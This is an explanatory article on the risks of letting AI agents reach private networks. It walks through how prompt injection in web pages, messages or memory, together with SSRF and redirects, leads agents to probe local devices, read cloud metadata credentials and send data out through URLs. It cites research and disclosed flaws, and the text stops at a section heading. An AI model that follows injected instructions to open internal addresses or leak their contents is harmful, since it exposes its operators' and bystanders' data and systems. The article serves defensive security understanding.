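# When should an AI agent be allowed to reach private networks?

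## What does it mean to let an agent reach a private network?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let its output start actions, such as running a command, sending a message or opening a web page. Many agents that can open web pages can also open addresses that outsiders can't, such as the settings page of a home router, a company's internal wiki or a database on the machine where the agent runs. The operator, who installs and configures the agent, can often decide whether it may reach those addresses. The choice matters because the agent reads text from strangers, some of whom are trying to steer it.

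A fetch tool is any tool with which an agent opens a web address, including a browser that it controls. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a simple one. Suppose a user gives the model, Claude, the address of an article and asks for a summary. Claude produces a structured request that names the tool and the address. Anthropic's servers download the page and add its text to Claude's context, which is all the information the model can use as it writes. Claude then writes the summary. This tool only reads pages, and it does not support those that need JavaScript to display. A browser tool does more. The one described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* can click buttons, fill in forms and work on sites where the user has signed in.

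Ordinary code, not the model, sends each network request from a particular machine, and that machine's location on the network determines what the request can reach. The reply then enters the same context as the user's instructions. Anthropic warns developers that the tool can leak data wherever Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive information.

### Addresses that work only inside

Machines on the internet find each other by numeric address, and most of these addresses lead to the same place from anywhere. MDN's *Local network access*, a page from a reference site for web developers, gives the example of 104.18.27.120, which belongs to example.com wherever the request comes from. The address 192.168.0.1 leads to a different device on each network, and 127.0.0.1 always leads back to the machine using it. A draft browser standard, WICG's *Local Network Access*, calls these three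 kinds of address public, local and loopback. Local and loopback addresses are private, meaning they work only inside a machine, a home, an office or a cloud network.

The table lists the ranges an agent is most likely to encounter. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all the addresses in a block share, so a smaller number means a bigger block. For example, 10.0.0.0/8 holds about 16.8 million addresses, while 192.168.0.0/16 holds only 65,536.

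| Range | Runs from and to | What usually sits there | IPv6 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8 | 10.0.0.0 – 10.255.255.255 | Company networks, internal networks of cloud accounts | fc00::/7 |
| 172.16.0.0/12 | 172.16.0.0 – 172.31.255.255 | Company networks, software containers on one server | fc00::/7 |
| 192.168.0.0/16 | 192.168.0.0 – 192.168.255.255 | Home and small-office networks: router, printer, storage, cameras | fc00::/7 |
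| 127.0.0.0/8 (loopback) | 127.0.0.0 – 127.255.255.255 | Other programs on the same machine: databases, test sites, admin pages | ::1 |
| 169.254.0.0/16 (link-local) | 169.254.0.0 – 169.254.255.255 | Devices on one link that gave themselves an address; on cloud machines, the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 | fe80::/10 |
| 100.64.0.0/10 (shared) | 100.64.0.0 – 100.127.255.255 | Links between internet providers and their customers' routers; machines on some VPNs | none |

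A cloud machine reads its own settings, and often temporary credentials, from the cloud metadata service at the internal address in the fifth row. IANA's official registers, *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009) and *IPv6 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2006), mark every range in the table as not globally reachable.

*IANA-Reserved IPv4 Prefix for Shared Address Space* (Weil, Kuarsingh and colleagues, 2012) requested the shared range, 100.64.0.0/10, because public addresses were running out and internet providers had to put many customers behind one. The providers needed addresses for the link to each customer's router that would not clash with those inside the customer's home. VPNs such as Tailscale, which join scattered machines into one private network, now use the range too, according to *Security*, part of Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes Agent. If an operator has linked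 a laptop, a home server and an office machine this way, the valuable things may be in that range.

IPv6, the newer and far larger address system, makes private addresses harder to identify. APNIC's *IPv6 address types*, a guide from the Asia-Pacific address registry, lists fc00::/7 as the counterpart to the three blocks at the top of the table. But an IPv4 address can also be written in IPv6 notation, so ::ffff:192.168.0.1 is still the home router. Machines inside a company may also have IPv6 addresses that look public. WICG acknowledges that its rules count most addresses on an IPv6 intranet as public, and suggests that administrators override the classification. It calls its way of sorting addresses "imperfect and theoretically-unsound", a stand-in for whether one machine could reach another directly.

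### Why services there often ask for no password

Private addresses were introduced to conserve IP addresses. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) set out the first three blocks for machines that had little need of the outside world, such as an airport's departure displays and a retail chain's cash registers. Any organisation could use the blocks without asking anyone, because an address had to be unique only within that organisation. Thousands of networks can each have a machine at 10.0.0.5, so the wider internet cannot deliver anything to that address. A machine with such an address could communicate with the outside only through a gateway. The memo's security section reads in full, "Security issues are not addressed in this memo."

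Nevertheless, people came to use the isolation as a form of access control. They assumed that anyone who could connect was an insider and did not need to log in. This is trust by network position. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built an example for an experiment. Their test application, TicketOracle, is a concert-ticket site with an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The site's administrative interface holds user records and can create or delete users and events. It listens only on 127.0.0.1, so a customer's computer cannot connect to it, but the assistant can because it runs on the same server. The assistant's fetch tool requests an address without sending any login credentials, and the interface responds.

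Home networks are less carefully secured. Routers and printers usually have a management password, but MDN points out that many owners never change the default, and that makes a well-known attack easier. A malicious site sends a request to the visitor's router and changes its DNS settings, which determine where each website name leads. The attacker then chooses which server answers when someone in the house types their bank's address. Many local devices also don't encrypt their web traffic with HTTPS, because their owners have trouble getting trusted certificates for them.

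Many internal services require a login, and the share that don't varies by network. Still, browser makers have taken the exposure seriously enough to design a remedy. Under WICG's draft, when a public website tries to contact a local device, the browser prompts the user to allow or deny the connection.

The draft exempts requests that come from the loopback address, on the grounds that software on the user's device already has the "most privileged vantage point" on the network. That reasoning is fine for a media player, because its developers decided in advance what it would contact. An agent has the same vantage point, but its next destination may depend on text it just read on someone else's website.

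### Where the request starts

If an agent opens http://192.168.0.1 with a fetch tool that runs on the user's laptop at home, the request goes to the home router. OpenAI's desktop app includes a browser that also runs on the user's computer, and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for local development, which means viewing pages served from the developer's own machine.

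OpenAI's cloud browser, by contrast, runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user's machine is off. From there, 192.168.0.1 refers to whatever device has that address in the data centre, if any. The browser cannot reach the user's router unless somebody has set up a connection back to the user's network. Similarly, Nous Research says that the hosted page-reading services Hermes Agent can use fetch pages from their own servers, so they cannot reach the operator's local network even when the operator has allowed access to private addresses.

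That is good news for the home, but the vendor has a private network too. In November 2025, SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reported a flaw that security engineer Jacob Krut found while building a custom GPT, a personalised version of ChatGPT. Builders can give a custom GPT the web addresses of outside services, and OpenAI's code did not check these addresses properly. Krut supplied one that led to the metadata service of Azure, the Microsoft cloud on which that part of ChatGPT ran. He could obtain an access token there that could have let him into OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it.

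An operator who runs an agent on a rented server faces a smaller version of the vendor's problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), a public record of a software flaw, concerns LibreChat, a ChatGPT-like program that people host themselves. In version 0.8.1-rc2, the default configuration did not restrict which services an agent could contact, so agents could reach internal components of the installation, including the interface that handles document retrieval.

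An agent whose browser runs in the cloud can still reach a private network. Smooth, a company that sells cloud browsers for agents, routes the browser's traffic through the user's machine by default. This lets the remote browser open localhost (the usual name for 127.0.0.1) and devices on the home network, which the company advertises as a convenience for testing local applications. An operator needs to find out which machine a product's requests finally leave from, because that can't be inferred from where the model runs, and where the browser runs can be misleading.

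### Injection, forgery, deputies and boundaries

Security engineers have four terms for the ways this access can harm its owner. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into a chat or leave it somewhere for the agent to find. In one TicketOracle scenario, the attacker posts a concert review that contains a hidden instruction disguised as a policy update. It claims that an internal address is now on the assistant's allow-list (the only destinations an agent may contact). Later, an ordinary customer asks about the concert, and the agent reads the review along with the price and the date.

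*Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) means making a program send a request to an address that it can reach but the attacker cannot. The attack is older than AI agents. For example, a website that imports pictures from any address is vulnerable, because someone can enter an internal address instead. On TicketOracle, the attacker gets the assistant to open http://127.0.0.1:8000/admin/users and reads the customers' details in its reply.

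Prompt injection and SSRF often occur together, but prompt injection targets the model, while SSRF targets the code that sends requests. The flaw that Krut found was in OpenAI's handling of addresses, and exploiting it did not require fooling a model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually does not create the weakness. In their test application, the weakness is a fetch tool that accepts any address, and the model passes it the attacker's address. If they are right, a better-behaved model would make the attack rarer without removing the weakness.

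A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who has none. In a June 2025 request for a review of the browser proposal, Hubert Chao applied the term to an ordinary browser. A person visits evil.com, and the page uses their browser to attack their printer. The printer receives a request from its owner's computer, and nothing in the request shows that someone else caused it. An agent with a fetch tool can be tricked in the same way.

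Last, a *trust boundary* is the line at which a system has to start checking requests or data instead of trusting them. TicketOracle's design puts that line around the server, with customers outside and the administrative interface inside. The assistant is inside the line but takes its instructions from people outside it, so the line no longer separates customers from the administrative interface.

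### What the operator agrees to

Hermes Agent controls access to private networks with a setting called `allow_private_urls`, which is off by default. Nous Research describes it as "a deliberate trust boundary" and says operators should enable it only where letting the agent run "arbitrary prompt-injected URLs against the local network is an acceptable risk."

Access to a private network lets an agent do some tasks that were impossible before, such as reading the internal wiki or using a language model that runs on another machine in the house. The operator also accepts the risk that an attacker may pick some of the addresses the agent opens, including addresses on the local network. It is hard to allow the useful requests while blocking the attacker's, because the router or the wiki receives the same kind of request from the same machine in both cases.

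Nous Research does not define "acceptable". A usable meaning is that the people who would bear the loss know of it and have agreed to it, so the operator's own agreement may not be enough. Someone who lives alone with a laptop and a router can make the decision alone, but someone with flatmates cannot entirely do so, because the router's DNS settings direct everybody's traffic. An employee who connects an agent to the office network puts the employer's data at risk, and possibly the records of customers who have never heard of the agent.

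Adding up the expected gains and losses is worth doing, but a positive total isn't enough to justify going ahead, because the operator may get all the gain while a flatmate or a customer takes all the loss. Asking every affected person for consent is often impractical, and in an organisation someone with the authority to agree for the others, such as the person responsible for the network, has to decide. That person still needs to know what an injected address could do on this particular network and how likely the agent is to open one.

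## How can a web page make an agent contact a private address?

The server behind a web page usually cannot connect to a device on someone's home network. But an agent inside that network may read the page, and text on the page can influence which address the agent opens next.

Suppose Nora asks an agent on her laptop to turn an online lasagne recipe into a shopping list. Her home network includes a storage box that lets any device in the house see its list of files without a password.

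1. An attacker posts a comment under the recipe, formatted so that human visitors won't notice it. The comment tells AI agents to open an address on the local network and pass what they find to another website.
2. Nora's agent fetches the recipe. The comment enters the model's context along with the ingredients and Nora's request.
3. The model treats the comment as part of its task and issues a tool call that names the private address.
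4. Code on the laptop sends the request. The storage box receives it from a device in the house and answers as usual.
5. The list of files enters the model's context.
6. The model issues another tool call, this time to the attacker's website, with some of the file names written into the address. The attacker finds them in his server's log.

Nora gets her shopping list and may never notice the attack. Only the third and sixth steps depend on what the model writes, and the attack fails if the model ignores the comment. In the other steps, ordinary software works as its developers intended.

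The attacker has never seen Nora's network, so he has to guess the address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also make the attacker guess in their experiment, where he knows only that administrative pages tend to have conventional names. They consider this typical of SSRF, where attackers rely on default ports and the standard addresses of cloud metadata services. Home routers and storage boxes have predictable addresses too, and the attacker loses very little by guessing wrong.

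Most of this chain has worked on real products. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its attacks on several agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent. The firm doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. It planted instructions in public code snippets and PDF files. In one attack, the agent opened a second website where the user was logged in, took a name from the page and sent it out inside a web address. The second website was public, but the attack would work in much the same way on a private address that the browser could reach.

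### Probing, reading and changing

An attacker may want to learn whether a service exists at a private address, read what it returns, or change something there.

Probing is the least harmful. A port is a number that directs a connection to a particular program on a machine, and port 22 is usually used for remote login. In one TicketOracle scenario, the attacker has the assistant try port 22 on the assistant's own server and infers from the answer whether a program is listening. Even an error message can help the attacker, because a refused connection differs from one that gets no response. The attacker can use the result to choose his next target. Websites can also probe a visitor's network to recognise the visitor later by the devices on it. Chrome for Developers (2025) cites this as one reason Chrome now asks permission before a site connects to local devices.

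Reading private data harms its owner only if the data can get out. When the file list enters the agent's context on Nora's laptop, the attacker doesn't have it yet, although if another company hosts the model, the list has already gone to that company's servers. Trail of Bits therefore treats the injected text, the arrival of sensitive data and its departure as separate parts of an attack. The firm counts any tool that can make web requests as a possible way out. It got data out through a Google search by adding rare search terms whose use an attacker can monitor, so limits on outgoing data have to cover familiar websites too.

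The planted concert review in TicketOracle gives the attacker a less direct way to get data out. When an ordinary customer asks about a Metallica show, the assistant includes the users' names and phone numbers in its answer. This is already a leak, because the customer has no right to see them. To get them himself, the attacker can return to the public chat and ask about the same concert.

A web page can make an agent change data on a private network even if the agent has no way to send data out. TicketOracle's fetch tool sends only GET requests, the kind a browser sends when it opens a page. By convention, a GET request retrieves information without changing anything, but developers don't always follow the convention. The test site's administrative interface deletes a user when anyone opens a particular address, so a tool that looks read-only can delete records.

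In a variant called blind SSRF, the interface deletes the user and returns an empty reply. The assistant can report only that the request went through, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had to check a server log to confirm that it had arrived. An attacker who wanted only the deletion doesn't need the log. A safeguard that inspects only outgoing data would miss this attack.

Some changes also give the attacker lasting access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a benchmark called WASP, in which the attacker's goals include adding a collaborator or an access token to a self-hosted GitLab site, where a company keeps its code. WASP measures success by the state of the application afterwards, regardless of what the agent reports. With a token, an attacker who can reach the site some other way may be able to return without the agent.

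### When opening any address is the feature

Ordinary SSRF results from a developer's mistake. The website that imports pictures needed only public addresses and should have refused the rest. But a general research agent has to open addresses that nobody listed in advance, because its job is to find them.

OSV's *GHSA-8f4v-xfm9-3244* (2026), a public record of a software flaw, describes a bug in praisonaiagents, a Python package for building agents. The package's web-crawling tool passed every address it received, unchecked, to the code that sends requests. Any agent with the package's "researcher" set of tools had the crawling tool by default. Text on a crawled page could direct the agent to internal services or to the credentials in a cloud metadata service, and in some installations the tool could open files on the machine running it. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7 out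 of 10, and version 1.5.128 fixed it.

The recommended fix rejects private addresses and leaves the public web open. So access to any public page was intended, and the error was the missing check on private addresses. An operator who turns on private access deliberately removes much the same check, at least for the addresses the setting covers. A request that OSV records as a vulnerability in one installation may therefore be permitted in another.

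TicketOracle is closer to the ordinary case, because its assistant needs only information about concerts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier and that the application build the address. This is a good solution for a ticket shop, but it would make a general-purpose agent useless.

Unlike a picture importer, an agent's model can refuse a request, and some of the models tested on TicketOracle refused every time. But the model can also use one reply to prepare the next request. OSV's demonstration of credential theft takes two requests. The first returns the name of a role in the cloud account, and the second uses that name to get the credentials. In ordinary SSRF, the attacker has to see the first reply and then send the second request himself. An agent could make both requests from one planted text, because it reads the first reply. TicketOracle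 did not test this, since its attackers always supplied the complete address, but agents in the Trail of Bits attacks did build addresses out of what they had just read.

### What browsers prevent and agents can do

Browsers have faced a similar problem for decades. Web pages can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs, and the browser often sits inside a private network. The main protection is the same-origin policy, which compares origins. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how strict the comparison is. The http and https versions of one page have different origins, and so do two pages on the same host if only one uses port 8080. The recipe site and Nora's storage box also have different origins.

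W3C's *Same Origin Policy* says that one origin may broadly send information to another but may not receive information from it. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2* explains that sending includes opening an address or submitting a form. A ban on sending would also ban links between websites, without which there would be no web. The ban on receiving matters most for private networks. Willison (2010), in *Why do browsers allow cross-domain JavaScript to execute but not XMLHttpRequests?*, calls the policy "principally about intranets", since without it an outside page could use an employee's browser to copy a secret document from the company's internal site.

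In *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), a malicious page uses its permission to send requests to make the visitor's browser change something on another site. The browser attaches the visitor's login cookies, so the other site may treat the request as the visitor's own. The attack on home routers that changes their DNS settings works this way, and according to MDN, an attacker could also replace the router's firmware, the software built into it. The attacker never sees the router's reply, but the attack doesn't require it.

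An agent can also get around the browser's rule against reading another site's replies. A script on the recipe page could not read the storage box's list of files, because the browser would withhold the reply. But Nora's agent reads the list as text, keeps it in its context and writes it into a request to a third site. This can happen even when the browser's policy is working correctly, because the policy governs page scripts and the agent is not one.

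Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of websites. The agent first did a task on a site that held private data, such as an HR portal or a document workspace. It then did a task on a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions to copy that data into the second site. All five agentic browsers copied the data in many runs. When the researchers removed the planted instructions, they saw no copying between the separately visited sites.

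Data also leaked in a different setup that involved no attacker. The researchers put one site inside a frame on another, as many pages do to display adverts, and asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on the outer site. The agent included the framed site's data every time. The pages were mostly synthetic and the experiment was not about private networks, but the agent's record of what it has read works the same way for text from an internal site.

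Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven agentic browsers and found large differences. Firefox's AI mode gave the model only the text of the outer page, without frames, and couldn't act on the page. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode read frames from other origins and followed instructions on a page, and the researchers used it to carry data from one origin to another. They found the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, but had no working injection for any of the three. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. The study therefore shows more about what these browsers permit than about how easily an attacker can fool the models. Where a browser permits the transfer, protection between sites depends on the model resisting injected text.

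Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe *cross-origin action forgery*, the agent's version of CSRF, in which injected text makes the agent fill in and submit a form on another site. This is harder to stop than ordinary CSRF. Websites commonly defend against CSRF by putting an unpredictable value in each form, which an outside page can't read, and rejecting submissions without it. But an agent that opens the form and submits it sends the value too.

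Passwords may not protect internal sites either. The agentic browsers that Trail of Bits attacked automatically reused the user's cookies, unlike TicketOracle's fetch tool. Such a browser can open an internal wiki if its user has already logged in.

The browser's permission prompt for local devices covers only some of these cases. WICG notes that Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, applies the prompt when a frame within a page navigates to a local address, but not yet when the main page does. An agent that opens the router's address in the main tab is doing the same thing as a person who types it in, so the prompt probably won't appear.

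### Planted text and direct messages

The attacker who left the recipe comment must wait for an agent like Nora's to come across it. He usually doesn't know whose agent that will be, and he learns that the attack worked only if he receives data or something visibly changes. But he can leave one piece of text where thousands of agents may find it, and some of them will run on machines with access to private networks.

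An attacker can also target a particular user with malicious instructions. Trail of Bits sent them to an Instagram user in a direct message and waited for the user to ask an agent for a summary of recent messages. The agent then followed the instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other messages. An attacker can do the same through any inbox that an agent reads, even if strangers can't talk to the agent directly.

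An attacker does not have to wait if he can use a public-facing gateway, an agent service that accepts messages from strangers. In TicketOracle's direct attacks, the attacker types into the chat window, in one case posing as someone authorised to do maintenance. The agent replies in the same chat, so he can also receive any data there. If a request fails, he can reword it and try again within seconds. An operator can stop this kind of attack by closing the gateway to strangers, but the agent will still read what strangers have written elsewhere.

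The harmful request can also come long after the attacker's text arrives. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a constructed case in which a malicious page uses CSRF to write a false entry into an agent's long-term memory, without any model having to read anything at the time. The entry takes effect in a later session, when the agent retrieves it for an unrelated task. If the entry contained a private address, the log would show the agent opening that address with no suspicious page nearby.

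### When the page sends the request itself

The attacks described so far work only if the model follows the attacker's text. But if the agent uses a real browser, a script in the page can send a request to the private address before the model writes anything.

Microsoft (2026) demonstrated such an attack, which it named AutoJack, against AutoGen Studio, a tool for building experimental agents. The user asks an agent to summarise a web page, so the model makes no mistake by opening the page in the agent's browser. A script in the page then connects to AutoGen Studio, which is listening on localhost on the same machine.

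Three faults let the connection do damage. AutoGen Studio accepted connections labelled as coming from localhost, skipped the login check on this route even when the developer had turned logins on, and ran whatever program the request named. In the demonstration, it started the Windows calculator. Microsoft explains the first fault by saying that the agent's browser runs on the developer's machine. This explanation seems incomplete, because a browser normally labels a connection with the website whose script opened it, wherever the browser runs. The maintainers have fixed the faulty code, which never appeared in a version on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. Microsoft concludes that localhost "stops being a trust boundary" once an agent on the machine can both browse the web and talk to privileged local services.

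Sometimes a web page attacks the agent itself. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Oasis found a way to take over OpenClaw agents whose gateway listened only on localhost and had a password. The developer only had to visit a malicious website. A script on the site could open a WebSocket to the gateway, a two-way connection that the browser's cross-origin rules did not block. The script could guess passwords without limit because the gateway did not slow down local attempts, and after finding the right one, it could register as a trusted device.

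Chrome has since narrowed this route with a permission prompt. According to Localtonet, a company that offers tunnels to local servers, the prompt has covered ordinary web requests since Chrome 142 in October 2025 and WebSockets since Chrome 147. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so an agent's browser may not have the prompt. Even if it does, the prompt helps only if a person answers it, which is doubtful when the browser runs in the background.

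A simple fetch tool that runs no scripts avoids these attacks but can still follow a redirect, a server's reply that sends the visitor to another address. The model requests a public page, the attacker's server redirects the request to a private address, and the tool follows the redirect. The praisonaiagents tool followed redirects automatically, and according to OSV, checking only the first address would not have stopped the attack. The private page then enters the model's context as though it were the page the model requested. The attacker still needs a way to get the text out, unless he only wanted to trigger a change that opening the private address causes.

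## What could a misled agent do in a home, an office or a cloud account?

The damage from an injected address depends on what answers the request. If nothing answers, the attacker learns only that the address is empty. If a database that requires no login answers, a company may lose its customers' records.

The operator needs to know what each device or service lets someone do without a password, and whether the owner can undo the result. The owner can't take back a leaked file but can usually restore a changed setting easily, though the change may already have done harm.

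The table lists what is commonly found at private addresses in homes and offices. Products vary a lot, and the middle column describes a device whose owner never set up a login, not the average device.

| Target | What one request without a login may do | How far the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Show the model and firmware version; on a model with a security flaw, change settings | Restoring DNS settings takes minutes, but passwords typed into fake sites are gone |
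| Camera | Return a still image | Not at all once the image has left the house |
| Printer | Show its status and recent job names, or print a page | The wasted paper is trivial, but leaked job names stay leaked |
| Storage box | List or return shared files | Deleted files need a backup kept elsewhere; leaked files stay leaked |
| Smart plug, speaker or TV | Show identifiers, switch the power, play a video | Easily, unless the plug was powering a freezer |
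| Wiki | Return internal documents | Most wikis keep old versions, so edits are reversible, but leaks are not |
| Build server | Return logs and source code, sometimes with passwords in them | Staff must replace every password and check software they have already shipped |
| Database with a web interface | Return, alter or delete records | Backups bring back deleted records but don't undo a leak |
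| Container controls | List programs and their passwords, or start a program that controls the machine | Often only by reinstalling the machine and replacing its passwords |
| Model server | List, run or delete models | The owner can download the models again |

### The home

Nora's storage box is a bad case. Once the agent has the list of files, one more request can return last year's tax return.

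Most routers are harder to attack because their settings pages require a password, and logging in usually takes a POST request, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form. A fetch tool that sends only GET requests can't submit the form, so even a factory-default password keeps it out of many routers. An agent that controls a browser, however, can look up the default password for that model and type it in. If it then changes the DNS settings, the owner can reverse that quickly, but few people ever look at the page where the change would show.

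Some smart-home devices act on a bare GET request. Shelly's first generation of smart plugs and relays had no password by default, and the maker's documentation gives an address that switches the power when anything on the network opens it. That is harmless if the plug controls a lamp but could be dangerous if it controls a space heater.

*Web-based Attacks to Discover and Control Local IoT Devices* (Acar, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this kind of attack from a malicious web page. The page collected unique device identifiers and the household's precise location from devices on the visitor's network. It could also reboot devices and play videos the attacker chose. To read the devices' replies, the researchers had to get around the browser's same-origin policy, which doesn't restrict an agent's fetch tool.

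*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the largest measurement of home networks, predates today's agents. It analysed scans of 83 million devices in 16 million households, which users of an antivirus program had started themselves. Fewer than 17% of TP-Link routers in North America had guessable passwords, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. People who run security scans may be more careful than others, or more worried about a problem they already have, so the sample could make home networks look either more or less secure than they are.

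These figures are most useful for judging agents that can log in. They don't show how many homes would return something valuable to a single GET request without a password, which is what an operator with a simple fetch tool would want to know. A household can check its own devices in an afternoon by opening each one's address in a private browser window and noting what appears before any login.

### The office and the developer's machine

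Offices have more to lose from an agent that only reads data. An internal wiki may hold customer lists, salary discussions and occasionally a password that someone pasted in. Build servers, which turn source code into finished software, keep logs that sometimes contain passwords too. If an agent leaks a password, the company must replace it, and an attacker may already have used it to get into another system.

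On a developer's machine, loopback services often require no login, but how much an agent can do with them depends partly on the protocol. PostgreSQL and MySQL, two common databases, use their own protocols rather than HTTP, so an agent with a fetch tool can learn little more than that a database is there. Elasticsearch, a search database, does use HTTP, and before version 8 was released in 2022 it required no login by default, so an agent could read its records with a GET request or erase them with a DELETE request.

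Container controls are the most dangerous item in the table. A container is a packaged program that runs partly separated from the rest of the machine, and Docker is the best-known software for running containers. Docker normally receives commands through a special file on the machine, which a fetch tool can't open, but some developers also let it accept commands over the network without a login. A GET request can then list the running containers and the settings passed to them, which often include database passwords. A POST request can start a new container with access to the machine's whole disk, and whoever controls that container in effect controls the machine.

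Putting the agent in a container doesn't always help. In August 2025 Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074, that let any container reach Docker's control interface at a private address without logging in. An agent with a terminal could have used it to start more containers from inside the one meant to confine it.

A server that only runs a language model is a poor target. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has no login by default, but an attacker gains little from a list of someone's models. A model gateway is a much better target because it passes requests from a company's applications to outside AI providers and holds the keys that the company pays for. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet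 and found that 294 still used the example administrator key, sk-1234. Anyone with that key could get the providers' keys, and in Wiz's tests it also led to permissions in the cloud account.

All of those gateways were reachable from the internet, so the 10% figure can't be applied to gateways inside offices. Staff may be more careless with a service they think outsiders can't reach. But people who leave a gateway open to the internet are probably careless about keys too. A tool that can't set request headers would have trouble using even a key everyone knows, because LiteLLM expects the key in a header.

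### What the cloud metadata service hands out

In a cloud account, the most valuable private address is usually the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, makes it available to every virtual machine in its EC2 service. Much of what it returns is routine, such as the machine's hostname and the disk image it started from. But if the operator has attached a role to the machine, the service also returns that role's credentials.

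A role is a set of permissions, such as reading certain files or starting other machines. Software on the machine needs credentials to use those permissions. Developers used to write long-lived credentials into their code, where they leaked. The metadata service replaced these with temporary credentials that AWS changes frequently. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the service has a link-local address so that only software on the machine can reach it. The service therefore also relies on network position, in this case to protect the credentials to a cloud account.

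The credential theft in OSV takes two requests, one for the role's name and one for its credentials. Under version 1 of the service, both are plain GETs that need no password or special header. The second reply contains an access key, a secret key and a session token as ordinary text, so a fetch tool that can only open pages can collect all of it.

With those three values, the attacker no longer needs the agent. The interfaces that control a cloud account are on the public internet, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) points out that stolen credentials work from anywhere unless the owner has restricted them. Datadog, a company that monitors cloud systems, found that 55% of organisations using AWS had some such restriction, called a data perimeter, up from 40% in 2025. Most applied it to individual resources, not to the whole organisation.

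The damage then depends on the role. A thief can do almost nothing with credentials that only write log entries, but can read all the stored data if the role has read access to every storage bucket. Some permissions are more powerful than they look. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of a standard AWS policy for buying software from the AWS marketplace. An attacker with that policy can start a new machine, attach a more powerful role to it and become administrator of the account.

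The credentials expire within hours, and an administrator can block them sooner. That limits how long a thief can use them, but copying a storage bucket may take only minutes. If the role allows it, the thief can also create a new user with a permanent key that still works after the first credentials expire.

### What version 2 stops

AWS introduced version 2 of the metadata service in November 2019. A program now has to go through these steps, which AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* sets out:

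1. The program sends a PUT request, a type that web services mostly use to store data and that ordinary browsing never produces. A header on the request states how long the session should last, from one second to six hours.
2. The metadata service replies with a secret token that is valid only on that machine.
3. The program sends its GET requests as before, with the token in a header. If the operator has made version 2 compulsory, a request without a valid token gets a 401 error, meaning "unauthorized".

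The service also refuses a PUT request with an X-Forwarded-For header, which intermediary servers usually add when they pass on somebody else's request.

The last protection is a hop limit. Every packet on a network carries a counter. Each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The reply containing the token starts with a counter of 1, so it can reach a program on the same machine but can't travel any further. AWS intended this to protect machines misconfigured to forward outsiders' traffic. It also affects containers that have their own internal network, because they are one hop further away.

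Many operators need containers to reach the service, so they raise the hop limit. AWS's own operating system, Amazon Linux 2023, requires version 2 but sets the default hop limit to 2 so that containerised programs keep working, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. An agent in a container there can get a token if it can send the PUT request.

An operator can work out the effect from what the agent's tools can send.

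| Agent's tool | Version 1 still available | Version 2 compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool that sends only GET requests | Can read the credentials | Cannot |
| Fetch tool that lets the model choose the request type and headers | Can | Can |
| Browser in which the agent only opens pages, clicks and types | Can | Cannot |
| Browser tool that can also run the model's scripts or rewrite requests | Can | Often can |
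| Terminal or code tool | Can | Can, unless the hop limit or a firewall stops it |

Version 2 therefore works well for the simplest tools. AWS says its analysis of real SSRF flaws found that the PUT request and the token together stop "the vast majority", though it gives no count. AWS also found many flaws that let the attacker set any header. Such an attacker could meet the requirement on Microsoft's Azure, which is only a fixed, publicly known header. Azure already required that header when Krut got an access token through ChatGPT in 2025.

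Whether an agent with a browser can obtain the credentials depends on how it controls the browser. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by the security company BeyondTrust, examines AWS's platform for running AI agents, which gives each agent or tool a small virtual machine with its own metadata service. A script in a web page can't send the PUT request, because browsers block such requests to another site unless that site has agreed to them. But BeyondTrust obtained the credentials by controlling the browser with automation software that changes requests after they leave the page. BeyondTrust needed AWS permissions to connect that software, and a model that can only click and type couldn't have done the same.

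Version 2 offers almost no protection when an agent has a terminal, because software on the machine is supposed to be able to run the two-step exchange. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says users of AgentCore's code tool are meant to run any code they like, so version 1 only makes the credentials easier to get. Attaching no role is better protection. BeyondTrust notes that AgentCore's code and browser tools can run without one, which leaves the metadata service with no credentials to give out. AgentCore's main environment for agents requires a role, so the operator can only limit that role's permissions. Some agent products also block the metadata address regardless of the operator's settings, which protects the fetch tool but not necessarily the terminal.

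### How many machines still answer a plain request

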